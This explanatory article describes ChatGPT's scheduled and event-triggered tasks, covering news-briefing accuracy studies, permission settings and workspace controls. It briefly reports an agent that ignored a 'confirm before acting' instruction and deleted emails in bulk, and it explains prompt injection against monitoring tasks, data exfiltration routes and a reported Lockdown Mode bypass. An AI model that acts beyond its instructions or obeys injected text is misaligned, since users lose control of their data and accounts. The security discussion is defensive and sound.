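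*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied the timing of AI messages in group conversations. For the experiment, 89 people held 35 typed conversations, for example to plan a trip. Afterwards, they wrote 384 factual messages that could have helped their group and marked when each would have been welcome. The researchers then replayed the conversations one turn at a time to 15 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. At every turn, the model had to decide whether to post the message immediately or wait.

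Across all the models, 46.4% of the messages came before any participant would have wanted them, and only 1% came too late. When the models could read the whole conversation first, they placed 92.7% of messages at a time at least one participant found acceptable. So they could recognise a good moment in hindsight but could not wait for one. In the reasoning the researchers could inspect, about 93% of the justifications for speaking were based only on the message's relevance to the current turn, and the models hardly ever considered whether a better moment might come later.

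The difficulty of the task was part of the problem, as people from outside the groups, deciding live under the same conditions, were too early 39.7% of the time. The models' prompt also said they held information that could help the group, which may have encouraged them to speak. A group chat is very different from an hourly check on a web page, and an early alert about a price drop is usually welcome. The result matters more when news develops in stages. A task watching for a company's decision to close a factory might send an alert at the first rumour, because the rumour is relevant. Adding "only once the company has confirmed it" tells the model to wait.

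### ChatGPT Work and tasks that an app starts

Event-triggered tasks run in ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July 2026. Work is an agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a series of steps. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) says it can gather material from a user's apps and files, spend hours on a project, and produce finished spreadsheets, slides and documents. The user can follow its progress, change its direction and approve important actions. Work uses the technology behind Codex, OpenAI's agent for programmers.

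The June release notes didn't mention events. The launch post mentioned tasks that repeat "when an event occurs", and gave the example of updating a presentation when feedback arrives by email. OpenAI didn't list specific supported events until 25 August, when it announced that tasks in Work could respond to Gmail, Slack and GitHub, the website where many programmers store and review code.

The mechanism behind these tasks is a webhook, a message that one online service automatically sends to another when something happens. Setting up a task takes a few steps. The user connects a Gmail, Slack or GitHub account, opens Work, and describes the event and what ChatGPT should do about it. ChatGPT turns the description into three parts for the user to review:

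- The trigger is the kind of event that starts the task, such as a new Gmail message.
- The condition narrows it down, for example to messages from one sender or with a certain subject.
- The prompt is the instruction that the model carries out once a matching event arrives.

A parent might choose a new email as the trigger, the school's email address as the condition, and "if this announces a closure, tell me the date and the reason" as the prompt. When the school writes, Gmail alerts OpenAI, the event matches the condition, and the model starts processing the email. Since anyone can send an email, a broad trigger exposes the model to text from strangers, which creates security risks.

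Each app supports different events. Gmail tasks can respond to every new message or only to those from a particular sender or with a particular subject. Slack tasks respond to new messages in a channel, but the user must first add @ChatGPT to that channel. GitHub tasks respond to certain activity on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. OpenAI suggests using the feature to summarise an email announcing that registration is open, or to draft next steps after a client leaves feedback in Slack.

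Users can create these tasks on the web or in the mobile apps. The desktop app displays existing ones but can't create them or change their triggers. Bonifacic's Engadget report said the August update gave the new triggers to "paid accounts", which is slightly too broad because subscribers to Go, a paid plan, can't create them.

An event-triggered task avoids the wait between checks, so it should usually react much sooner than an hourly monitoring task, though OpenAI doesn't publish a typical reaction time. An event-triggered task should also raise fewer false alarms, because the model runs only when there is something to read. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the school sends 40 emails a month and two announce closures. If the model still catches 90% of closures and raises a false alarm in 1% of other cases, the parent would get 1.8 true alerts and about 0.4 false ones a month.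 Roughly five alerts in six would be right, compared with one in five for the hourly task.

The condition is the task's weak point, because a filter on the sender's address matches only that exact address. If the school starts writing from a new one, the task won't respond. It also won't respond if the Gmail connection has lapsed or the task is still waiting for an approval. In each case, as with monitoring, the user receives nothing. If a task has stopped responding, OpenAI advises checking the Scheduled page for a pause or a pending approval, and then checking that the app is still connected.

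### Thirty runs an hour

A user's event-triggered tasks can together run up to 30 times an hour and 720 times a day. A user could reach the daily cap only by hitting the hourly cap every hour for 24 hours, so in practice the hourly cap is the effective limit.

Thirty runs an hour is plenty for emails from a school, but a busy Slack channel could exceed that if colleagues post 200 messages during an outage. Because tasks share the cap, the channel could leave no runs for a Gmail task that the user cares about more. OpenAI doesn't explain what happens to events that arrive after the cap is reached, so ChatGPT may not process them later.

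OpenAI may group several events, presumably into a single run. If it put those 200 messages into batches of ten, they would need only 20 runs. Grouping may also add a delay, since the system would have to hold the first message while it collects the others. OpenAI doesn't state how long the system waits or how many events it combines. A prompt that begins "summarise the new message" may go wrong when a run contains ten, so "for each new message" is safer.

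Frequent runs may also use more of a plan's allowance. According to OpenAI, the amount of included usage that Work consumes depends on how much it has to do, so a task that rebuilds a presentation after every comment could consume a lot. An hourly or daily task that handles all the comments at once would often be better, even though an event could trigger the work sooner.

### Events from other apps

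On 29 September 2026, OpenAI extended event triggers beyond the original three apps. Supported plugins can now start an automation when something changes in the app they connect to. They use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for linking AI systems to outside tools and data. The user tells ChatGPT what to follow and what to do with matching updates, such as preparing a summary when new information arrives in a channel. The connected account must have access to the event and to any information the task uses.

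This moves part of the work to the companies that make the plugins. OpenAI built the August version around specific events in Gmail, Slack and GitHub, while a shared standard lets any supported plugin offer its own events. The announcement didn't list the apps that had done so, and installing a plugin doesn't guarantee that it offers any. ChatGPT's own Health and Finances features can't trigger tasks, so a user who wants to hear about an unusual card payment needs a task that checks on a schedule. OpenAI also hasn't said whether runs started by other apps count toward the limit of 30 an hour.

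## Daily briefings and news monitoring

A briefing is a selection of items that ChatGPT delivers on every run, such as five technology stories each weekday at seven. News monitoring uses a monitoring task to follow the news, for example to watch for the verdict in a particular trial.

Either kind of task can get a fact wrong. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, describes a 2025 case in which ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukraine's economy minister to President Zelensky, although the article it cited had the right name. The study also recorded outdated answers. When asked in late May 2025 who the Pope was, ChatGPT named Francis, who had died in April.

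AI assistants can also draw on poor sources. Google's Gemini answered a serious question about Elon Musk by quoting a satirical radio segment. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (September 2026) reported a similar problem with propaganda, identified by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF).

Omission and repetition are harder to spot, because every sentence in the briefing may be correct. A briefing can include five accurate stories but omit a more important one, or repeat an announcement the reader saw yesterday. Similarly, a news monitoring task can miss an alert or send a duplicate. It can also send a false alert based on old information, for example if it is watching for an interest rate cut and finds an article about last year's.

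### The suggested replacement for Pulse

Justin Bleuel of the ChatGPT team shared a prompt for replacing Pulse that is much more detailed than the one-sentence prompt on OpenAI's help page. A post in the forum thread *What has ChatGPT Pulse done to help you?* reproduces it. With this prompt, ChatGPT reviews the user's recent chats, saved memories and recurring interests at eight each morning, along with Gmail and Calendar if the user has connected them. It then researches anything timely and picks four to six items.

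The prompt ranks what to look for, starting with next steps on the user's own projects, then deadlines, appointments, bills and other practical matters. News about topics the user follows comes third, ahead of useful ideas and one discovery the user probably wouldn't have asked about. Each item needs a headline, a short explanation and the reason it is relevant that day, with a suggested action where appropriate and links for anything ChatGPT has looked up.

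Bleuel's prompt also includes rules against repetition and padding. ChatGPT may repeat an item only if "something meaningfully changed", and it must not "invent relevance" without enough evidence. But the prompt also requires at least four items, so on a morning with only one useful item, ChatGPT has to break either that minimum or the rule against inventing relevance. Asking for "up to six items" would avoid this conflict.

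Bleuel's prompt lets the model pick the items, as Pulse does, but the user can read and change the ranking, for example by moving news to the top or deleting the discovery. The user chooses the subject of an ordinary news briefing and the model chooses the stories. News monitoring gives the user the most control, since the model only has to judge whether a specified event has happened.

### What reviewers received

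In June 2026, the TechRadar reviewer asked ChatGPT for a quick summary of local events and critical information every weekday at eight. The only briefing described in the review covered the weather, the previous day's election news, and upcoming World Cup matches and their likely effect on traffic. The reviewer was pleased with it and reported no mistakes, but didn't describe checking any of the facts. The whole trial lasted about two days.

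The Android Authority reviewer used the feature for about a week, asking for the top five world stories and top five technology stories every weekday, each with a two-paragraph summary and direct links. ChatGPT followed the format and left out articles from the previous week. The reviewer thought it did a reasonably good job, but still preferred an RSS reader, a program that lists every new article from chosen sites, when working at a desk. The reviewer's main complaint was about slant, because users have little control over which stories ChatGPT favours unless they write a very detailed prompt, and even then the model makes the selection.

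The same reviewer asked ChatGPT to watch a software project on GitHub for critical security updates. It sent nothing for several days, then on the fifth day reported a major patch, explained which vulnerabilities it fixed and summarised how to install it. The review gives conflicting explanations for the silence. It first says that nobody had added new code, then later repeats ChatGPT's explanation that there had been only minor patches. The reviewer doesn't mention checking the project's history, and so might not have known if ChatGPT had missed an important patch earlier.

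As with late or missed runs, one person's trial can expose a fault but can't show how often it happens, particularly if the reviewer doesn't check the stories. Some journalists in the EBU and BBC study reported that checking a single response could take several hours.

Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, ran a longer test that closely resembled a daily briefing, though without the scheduling. Every morning in September 2025, he asked ChatGPT and six other chatbots for the five most important news events in Québec that day. The prompt, which Futurism quotes, required them to rank the stories, summarise each in three sentences and give the specific web address of at least one source. In J-Source, Roy reported many fabrications over the month. Perhaps the worst concerned an event that was actually caused by the withdrawal of Lion Electric buses over a technical fault. The models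 he tested are now more than a year old, but the test shows that asking for a source doesn't stop a chatbot from making things up.

### How accurate AI assistants are about the news

The EBU and BBC study is the broadest test of AI assistants' answers to news questions. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues, or answered "don't know".

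Across the four assistants, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. For ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, the figure was 36%, and sourcing was its most common problem, at 24%. The journalists knew the subject matter well but had an interest in the result, because their employers compete with AI assistants for readers.

Assistants did worst on questions about changing stories. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates into one misleading account. This is a concern for daily briefings, which consist largely of stories that are still developing.

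The EBU was still citing these figures in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study with newer models, but other researchers have tested some of those models.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen et al., 2026) tested six models in February 2026 with 2,100 multiple-choice questions, in six languages, about BBC stories published the same day. GPT-5 got 85.0% right, while the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6%. In a smaller test without answer options, accuracy across the models fell by 16 to 17 percentage points.

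More than 70% of the errors came from searching, when the model found either nothing relevant or an article on the same subject with different details. When it had the right article, it almost always answered correctly. Outdated information and confused dates caused only 1.8% of errors. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its responses but answered far fewer correctly, so a link is weak evidence that a story is accurate.

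ChatGPT did better in *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models with 3,135 prompts about politics and current events. GPT-5.5 made at least one false claim in 8.9% of its responses, the lowest share of the four, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24.6%. But GPT-5.5 scored lower than Gemini and Anthropic's Claude on source quality and neutrality. Its responses failed the neutrality test for leaning left 15.5 times as often as for leaning right, which gives some support to the Android Authority reviewer's worry about slant.

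The 8.9% may make ChatGPT look more accurate than it is. Wilde and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 through OpenAI's developer interface on a high reasoning setting, which many ChatGPT users won't have. They also checked the facts with an AI system built partly on GPT-5.5. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts, but the experts agreed only moderately with one another about which claims were false. Elections were harder than most subjects. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of the four models' answers to election questions had a factual error, compared with about 29% across all subjects.

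In a separate test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, the public affairs firm Dewey Square Group tested seven products on voting logistics before the US midterms. They were ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity, and Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews. McQue (2026) reported the test for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In the October results, 13.9% of answers were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Bot Mutiny, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms*, 2026).

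ChatGPT gave wrong or outdated information roughly one time in ten, compared with one in three for Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. OpenAI was moving ChatGPT from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 that month, so the answers may have come from more than one model.

People who give up on AI briefings won't necessarily get better information elsewhere. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a test in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked six chatbots and four search engines 30 questions based on propaganda. The chatbots were more likely to challenge the false claims.

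### Do the results apply to scheduled briefings?

Apart from Roy, these researchers tested answers to direct questions. None of them tested ChatGPT's scheduled tasks, so their error rates may not apply to a briefing.

Scheduled briefings are likely to contain similar mistakes because they also depend on a language model and a web search, and each one contains many claims. In the NewsBench test, about 0.85% of GPT-5.5's individual claims were false. If that rate held for a daily ten-story briefing with 40 checkable claims, the reader would see about one false claim every three days.

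Readers may also check a briefing less carefully than an answer to a question they asked. Someone who asks a question is already thinking about the subject and may notice an odd answer, while someone skimming ten items has less reason to stop at any of them. Even in ordinary use, only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026).

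A saved instruction can also go out of date. A request for daily news about "the health minister, Anna Smith" would contain a false premise once Smith left the job. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered some questions so that they rested on a false premise, models that had scored 88% to 96% on sound questions scored 19% to 70% on the altered ones.

But a direct question requires the model to find a particular fact, while a briefing can use any of the stories it finds. A failed search would therefore be more likely to leave a story out of a briefing than to produce a false one. Briefings may contain fewer wrong facts than these tests suggest, but they may also omit stories, which the tests didn't measure.

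A user can also choose the sources and format in advance, and a correction made once applies to every later run. Choosing sources does not ensure accurate sourcing, however. The EBU and BBC asked the assistants in their test to use a named broadcaster's material where possible, and ChatGPT still had significant sourcing problems in about a quarter of its answers, even though broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites had lifted the blocks for the test. In February 2026, GPT-5 cited the BBC only 0.2% of the time when every question came from a BBC article. A briefing "from BBC News" might therefore come from other sites' versions of the same stories.

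The studies are therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes a briefing may contain than to how often they will occur.

### Rewriting a vague request

In Tom's Guide's *I replaced my to-do list with ChatGPT Tasks*, the reviewer asked for a five-minute briefing every weekday at nine with "top AI news, trending AI tools and one actionable tip". The request doesn't define "top", name any sources or say how recent the news should be. It also asks for five minutes of reading even if nothing has happened. A more precise version might be:

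> Every weekday at 9 a.m., look for AI news published since 9 a.m. on the previous weekday. Use the news pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, plus Reuters and the Associated Press. Include a story only if a company has released something people can use now, or if a court or government has made a formal decision. Leave out rumours, funding rounds and opinion pieces. Give me up to five stories, with two sentences on each, and include the outlet, publication date and a link to the article. Repeat a story from an earlier briefing only if something has changed, and tell me what. If no story qualifies, write "Nothing today". If you can't open one of the sources, tell me which.

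The date range starts from the previous weekday because a briefing at nine on Monday that covered only "the last 24 hours" would miss everything from nine on Friday to nine on Sunday. The publication date helps the reader spot old news, though a new article can still describe an old event.

The threshold replaces "top" with conditions that the model can check and the reader can dispute. With "Up to five" and "Nothing today", the model doesn't need to pad the briefing. Because a message is due even when nothing qualifies, a missing briefing suggests that the run failed, as with a daily umbrella message.

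It helps to ask for the outlet's name as well as a link, because a named outlet lets the reader spot a weak source without opening anything. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *AI News Audit* tested several companies' models, with web search on, by asking about 140 Canadian news articles. The models linked to a Canadian site in 52% of responses but named a Canadian source in the text in only 28%.

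With a fixed list of sources, ChatGPT will miss stories that appear only elsewhere. A second, weekly task with the same threshold but no list could show what the daily one leaves out. No one has published a test of whether instructions like these reduce errors, so the user should open every link for the first few mornings and correct the prompt where the summaries don't match the articles.

The same details help with news monitoring. The prompt "Tell me about new OpenAI models" could become "Notify me when OpenAI makes a new model available to free accounts. Count only announcements on OpenAI's own site, dated after today." The date condition keeps old announcements from triggering the alert.

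## What a task may do while the user is away

A scheduled news briefing can mislead its reader, but it changes nothing outside ChatGPT. A task connected to Gmail or Slack may be able to send messages, and ChatGPT Work can fill in forms on websites. The user has usually agreed to these actions beforehand and is doing something else when they happen.

A user who gives permission in advance agrees to a kind of action without knowing the details. For example, someone who lets ChatGPT read their Gmail on Monday also lets it read whatever arrives on Thursday, whoever sends it. Approval covers a single action, such as sending a specific reply to a specific address, and the user can read the reply before agreeing.

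In an ordinary chat, the user is present and can step in if ChatGPT does something odd. A scheduled task may run hundreds of times after the user sets it up once. Its instructions stay the same while the emails and web pages it uses keep changing, and ChatGPT often reads them before the user does.

### From connecting an app to approving an action

Users give access one app at a time. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises them to choose an account that already has access to the information they need, and to review the requested permissions before connecting. A person with a separate mailbox for online orders could connect only that mailbox for a task that tracks parcels.

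A task can't open anything in another service that the user's connected account can't open there. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, the settings inside ChatGPT don't change that account's access. For example, if a user can't open a colleague's Google Drive folder, their task can't either.

Within that limit, the user decides when ChatGPT has to ask. OpenAI added this choice on 18 June 2026, the day after it launched the Scheduled page. Users could have ChatGPT always ask, ask before making changes, or ask only before important changes. The names have since changed. In July, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* listed an option called "Never ask". The current options depend on the app and account, and OpenAI lists four:

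- "Always ask" makes ChatGPT ask before it reads anything in the app or changes anything there.
- "Allow read actions" lets it read freely, but it must ask before making changes.
- "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it go ahead with actions that OpenAI's system treats as low-risk.
- "Allow all actions" is available only for some apps or accounts.

The default plugin setting is "Allow low-risk actions". Some actions would still need approval, such as OpenAI's example of emailing a running partner a training plan based on the user's health data.

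When a task reaches an action that needs approval, it pauses until the user reviews the action. OpenAI says that sending a message or changing data in another service "may" require approval, so a task might not pause for every such action.

Work has separate permissions for websites. Since 25 August 2026, Plus and Pro subscribers have been able to sign in to some sites through Work's browser and stay signed in for later tasks. OpenAI promises that Work will always ask before consequential actions, such as completing a payment or a reservation. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* found that "Always ask" was the default for any use of a site. A scheduled task that needs an unfamiliar website may therefore have to wait for the user's approval before opening it.

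### A reply that stops before sending

Suppose an electrician sets up a task in Work that responds when a customer emails about a booking, with the instruction "Check my calendar and reply with two free times." A customer emails at 10:05, while the electrician is on a roof. The email starts the task, and the model reads the message, checks the calendar and drafts a reply offering Tuesday at nine or Thursday at two.

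The task stops there under "Allow read actions", because sending an email is more than reading. At noon the electrician opens the draft, sees that Thursday's gap is too short for rewiring a kitchen, asks for a different time, and approves the new version. The pause prevents a bad booking, but the customer waits two hours for an answer.

Under "Always ask", the task would have stopped before reading the email or the calendar, so at noon the electrician would have found a request for access and no draft. Under "Allow low-risk actions", it would probably have stopped before sending the reply, judging by OpenAI's running-partner example. If Gmail offered "Allow all actions" and the electrician had chosen it, the task would have sent the reply within minutes with the unsuitable time in it.

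A task that often needs approval can get very little done. While it waits for approval, it doesn't respond to new events. If ten customers write in a day and the electrician handles one approval at each of three breaks, only three customers get a reply that day. OpenAI doesn't explain whether ChatGPT later returns to emails that arrived during a pause.

The electrician could avoid most of these pauses by having ChatGPT write the draft in the task's chat, then sending it manually. Having ChatGPT save the draft in Gmail might not help, because that changes data in Gmail and so may also need approval.

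Writing "ask me before sending" in the prompt is weaker protection than choosing a permission setting. In February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted a user of another AI agent, OpenClaw, who had told it to "confirm before acting", but it deleted emails in bulk. The user couldn't stop it by phone and had to run to the computer. A permission setting should still work when a model doesn't follow its prompt, because other software can block the action. OpenAI's sample request for meeting briefs "without sending messages or changing events" is therefore safer when the user has also chosen "Allow read actions".

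### Why monitoring is exposed to prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in a web page, email or file that an AI system wrongly treats as instructions from its user. A language model receives both the user's prompt and the page, email or file as text, and it can't always tell which sentences to obey. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help article about an optional security setting, calls this "a challenging research problem".

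Monitoring tasks are vulnerable because they read what other people write. Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it, and a website's owner can change a page after the user has chosen to monitor it. A person reading a reply in a chat might notice that ChatGPT had gone off topic, but the same problem in a background run might go unnoticed for hours.

Repetition adds to the risk, so a failure rate that seems negligible for a single question can matter for a task that runs all month. If a malicious page had a one in 1,000 chance of misleading the model at each reading, and the readings were independent, an hourly task that read the page 720 times in a month would have about a 51% chance of being misled at least once. The one in 1,000 figure is invented, and repeated readings of one page aren't really independent, so the real chance would probably be lower.

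The harm from an injected instruction depends on what the task can do. If the task can only read and report, the instruction might cause a false alert or suppress a real one. If it can also send information elsewhere, an attacker might obtain private data, known as data exfiltration.

Injected instructions can also spread through emails, files and code comments, as OpenAI demonstrated in September 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Prompt injection научилась размножаться через письма, файлы и комментарии к коду*). A task that answers emails without approval could in principle pass such instructions to the next inbox. If the task stops before sending, the user may notice something strange in the draft.

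### An outside look at ChatGPT Work

Five days after OpenAI released event-triggered tasks, Willison (2026) published *Understanding ChatGPT Work*, an account of what the product could do. Willison concluded that the product combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send stolen information to an attacker, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

A task that responds to new emails reads both private data and text written by strangers. Requiring approval before it sends an email blocks one way for the data to leave, but Work has others. Willison found that the part of Work that runs code could access the internet, and apparently could reach any site unless the user restricted the list. Later sessions could also open files that Work kept from earlier ones, so a task might have access to private data well beyond the inbox.

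Willison reported no successful attack and called the product's safety an open question. He asked OpenAI to explain how it protects Work, and guessed that it uses the same automatic review as Codex. His article is good evidence that a route for data theft could exist, but it doesn't measure how often OpenAI's defences would fail.

OpenAI says those defences include sandboxing (running software in a closed-off environment), protections against leaking data through web addresses, and monitoring. MacStories reported OpenAI's explanation that a second model checks website sign-in requests for signs of phishing, and that the user's password then goes straight to the browser without passing through the model.

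On 3 September 2026, OpenAI also announced extra monitoring for GPT-6 Astra to detect when an agent may have misinterpreted its instructions. The monitoring can pause or stop the conversation for the user to review. This could help if injected text diverted a task, though OpenAI presented it as a check on misunderstandings and didn't mention attacks. OpenAI's descriptions of these measures don't include a success rate for scheduled tasks, so they only partly answer Willison's question.

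### What Lockdown Mode does to scheduled tasks

Lockdown Mode restricts ChatGPT's connections to the web and other services, so an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI opened it to all logged-in users on 4 June 2026. Users with personal accounts can turn it on under "Security" in ChatGPT's settings.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says the mode disables certain tools "deterministically", meaning that the model cannot turn them on. Web browsing uses only pages that OpenAI has already cached, so no live request leaves its network. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

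OpenAI's help article doesn't mention scheduled tasks, but the restrictions suggest what would happen to them on a personal account:

| Task | Likely effect of Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| A fixed reminder | Should work as usual |
| A daily news briefing | May contain old stories or find none |
| A watch on a web page | May check an old copy and miss the change |
| A watch on Gmail | May fail because it can't reach the inbox |
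| A summary of recent spending | Won't work, because Finances is unavailable |

The mode's effect on Gmail is the hardest to predict. In June 2026, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reported that the mode blocked live access to connected apps and any changes to them. OpenAI now says the mode blocks both on personal accounts "when those actions conflict with its security protections", but doesn't list the cases.

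The task that watches a web page could fail without the user noticing. If it reads a cached copy that still shows last week's rent, it will find no change to report. Anyone who turns the mode on can check for this by using "Run now" on each important task and looking at the date of what it finds.

Users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. Each task posts to its own chat, so this might restore one task's access while the rest of the account stays restricted. OpenAI doesn't confirm that background runs follow the chat's setting. It also doesn't explain what happens to Work's internet access in Lockdown Mode. The help article says the mode doesn't affect network access in Codex, which shares its technology with Work.

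Lockdown Mode doesn't stop injected text from reaching the model. Such text in a cached page or an uploaded file could lead to a wrong answer. OpenAI also warns that data could still leak through enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features or new techniques.

TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported in November 2026 that researchers had bypassed Lockdown Mode and could have reached a user's entire chat history. The security company Check Point found the fault, and OpenAI fixed it on 18 September, according to 송 (2026) in *체크포인트, 챗GPT 락다운 모드 뚫었다…팝업 허점 하나로 대화·파일 빼낼 수 있었다*. In the older ChatGPT Classic app, the attack could work without a click from the user. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) also reported in *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Hijack a Victim's Session* that a different flaw let attackers hijack a victim's session. A fault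 elsewhere in ChatGPT can therefore expose data even when the user has chosen strict settings.

### A finance update the user didn't request

ChatGPT's Finances feature lets people in the United States connect bank and investment accounts and ask questions about their money. Connecting an account may also add the "Weekly finances update" to their task list.

OpenAI's help article explains this under the question "Why did I receive a Weekly finances update I did not create?" People who already used Finances may get a one-time notification when the task appears. They can stop it without turning off ChatGPT's other notifications. The article doesn't mention a way to decline the task while connecting an account, or a separate notice for new users.

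There is a reasonable case for this default. Someone who connects a bank account to ChatGPT presumably wants help with their spending, and a weekly summary could reveal a forgotten subscription before they think to ask. The task can't spend anything, because the Finances feature can't move money, pay bills or place trades, and the user can delete the task in a few seconds.

But a person who agrees to let ChatGPT answer questions about a bank account hasn't necessarily agreed to a weekly review. They may learn of the task only when the first update arrives, possibly in a phone notification that someone else can see. The default also seems inconsistent with how OpenAI handles event-triggered tasks, which users must create themselves even after connecting the app.

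OpenAI set a similar default for its Health feature on 14 September 2026, when it applied each person's general plugin setting to new Health connections. For many people, this means ChatGPT can use their health data without asking each time. OpenAI defended the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. That is a fair argument for a default, but up to 30% hadn't chosen it. The figure is also about using data when it is relevant to a conversation, which is different from starting a weekly task.

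The notice and the easy opt-out make the finance task a minor intrusion, but the user gets them only after the decision has been made. Asking a question such as "Would you like a weekly summary?" when the user connects the account would keep most of the benefit and remove the main objection.

### What employers can control

Administrators of a company or school workspace can restrict the tasks that members create. OpenAI distinguishes app access, which determines who may use an app, from app permissions, which determine when ChatGPT must ask before using it. Administrators can set one approval level for the whole workspace and a different one for a particular app. For some apps they can also choose which actions to allow, so a company might let ChatGPT search a mailbox but not send email from it.

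Event-triggered tasks are off by default in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*. An administrator must turn on "Allow event-triggered scheduled tasks" before members can create them. This default is sensible because an employee's task could expose company information to text from anyone who emails that employee.

Turning off a permission for one group may not remove it from everyone in that group. Since August 2026, Enterprise and Edu workspaces have combined many of the permissions from a member's roles, so a member keeps such a permission if any of those roles grants it. For example, if an administrator blocks an action for the finance team but allows it for all staff, an accountant in both groups can still perform it. Lockdown Mode works separately and can restrict the accountant whatever the other roles allow.

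In these managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every app. OpenAI advises administrators to enable only trusted apps for members who use Lockdown Mode, and to avoid actions whose effects an attacker could see. Posting to a Slack channel that outsiders can read is one such action. Reading from a trusted app is less risky, though the app may still hold the data an attacker wants.

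OpenAI introduced team tasks for Enterprise workspaces on 29 September 2026. Several colleagues can edit a recurring team task, but a shared connection determines what it can read and change, whoever wrote the instructions. If an administrator connects an account that can open every client's folder, a colleague who edits the task might be able to direct it to folders they can't open themselves. Connecting an account limited to one project's files would reduce that risk.

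### Which records exist, and what they omit

Enterprise customers can retrieve records of ChatGPT use through OpenAI's Compliance API, which connects to the software organisations use for audits and investigations. OpenAI says the API covers scheduled tasks. OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* adds that the company's compliance logs record every request ChatGPT makes to a connected app. OpenAI is more cautious in another version of its guidance, where it says coverage depends on the app, the product and the workspace's configuration. An organisation that relies on these logs should run a test task and check what appears.

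The Compliance API leaves out shared task links and the snapshots saved with them. If an employee shares a task that names a client and later edits the name out of the original, an investigator using the API can't retrieve the shared version. Administrators can turn off chat and task sharing in the workspace.

Unexplained changes are harder to investigate on personal accounts, because ChatGPT's data export doesn't include scheduled tasks. *When questioned, ChatGPT explicitly acknowledged that it could not determine why* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes a recurring task that ran on 16 October 2026 and was disabled by the next day, with no explanation or record of the cause. ChatGPT wrote the account, so it is weak evidence of what happened, but it illustrates how little information a user may have.

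### Patient information

OpenAI tells organisations that use ChatGPT for Healthcare, its product for medical providers, not to use event-triggered tasks to send, store or process protected health information. Under US law, that term broadly means health information that a provider or insurer holds about an identifiable patient. The tasks are off by default in these workspaces. They also fall outside OpenAI's business associate agreement, the contract that US health privacy rules require before an outside company handles patient information for a provider.

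Careful wording in the prompt doesn't avoid this. A clinic might ask only for a daily count of emails about cancelled appointments. But if each new email starts the task, ChatGPT has to process a message that may contain a patient's name and the reason for the visit, even if neither appears in the count. Requiring approval before the task sends anything wouldn't help either, because ChatGPT would already have processed the message.

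The warning applies specifically to event-triggered tasks. Before creating a task that runs at a set time and uses patient information, a clinic should check whether its agreement covers that use.

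## Which plans include scheduled tasks, and with what limits

Go subscribers almost certainly had access to scheduled tasks when OpenAI launched the Scheduled page in June 2026. The release notes left them out, but OpenAI's post on X included them. OpenAI's help article from that month left both Go and Edu out of its answer to "Who can use scheduled tasks?" That answer was probably incomplete, because the same article gave Go users a limit of three active tasks and Edu users a limit of ten. Sood reported the same limit for Go the day after the launch.

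Free accounts got nothing at first, and Engadget reported that there was no word on when they might.

### What free accounts gained in August

Free accounts gained a smaller version on 25 August, just under ten weeks after the launch. It allows up to three active tasks. Each runs once or repeats at most daily, within a broad time window, and events can't trigger them.

Three tasks are enough for a morning briefing, a weekly reminder and a daily check on something that changes slowly. But a time window doesn't suit one of the examples Fortune (2025) gave for the original beta, a summary of the day's financial news "at market close". If a free user scheduled it for the afternoon, it might arrive while the market was still open, so the evening would be safer.

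Someone who moves from Free to Go gets no extra tasks and still can't use event triggers, but probably does get exact times and hourly runs. OpenAI says exact times and hourly runs need an "eligible paid plan" and doesn't list which plans qualify. However, it applies the once-a-day rule only to free users, while it names both Free and Go when it rules out event triggers. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Go?* still lists tasks as something Go adds to the Free plan, but that has been out of date since August.

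### Limits and prices

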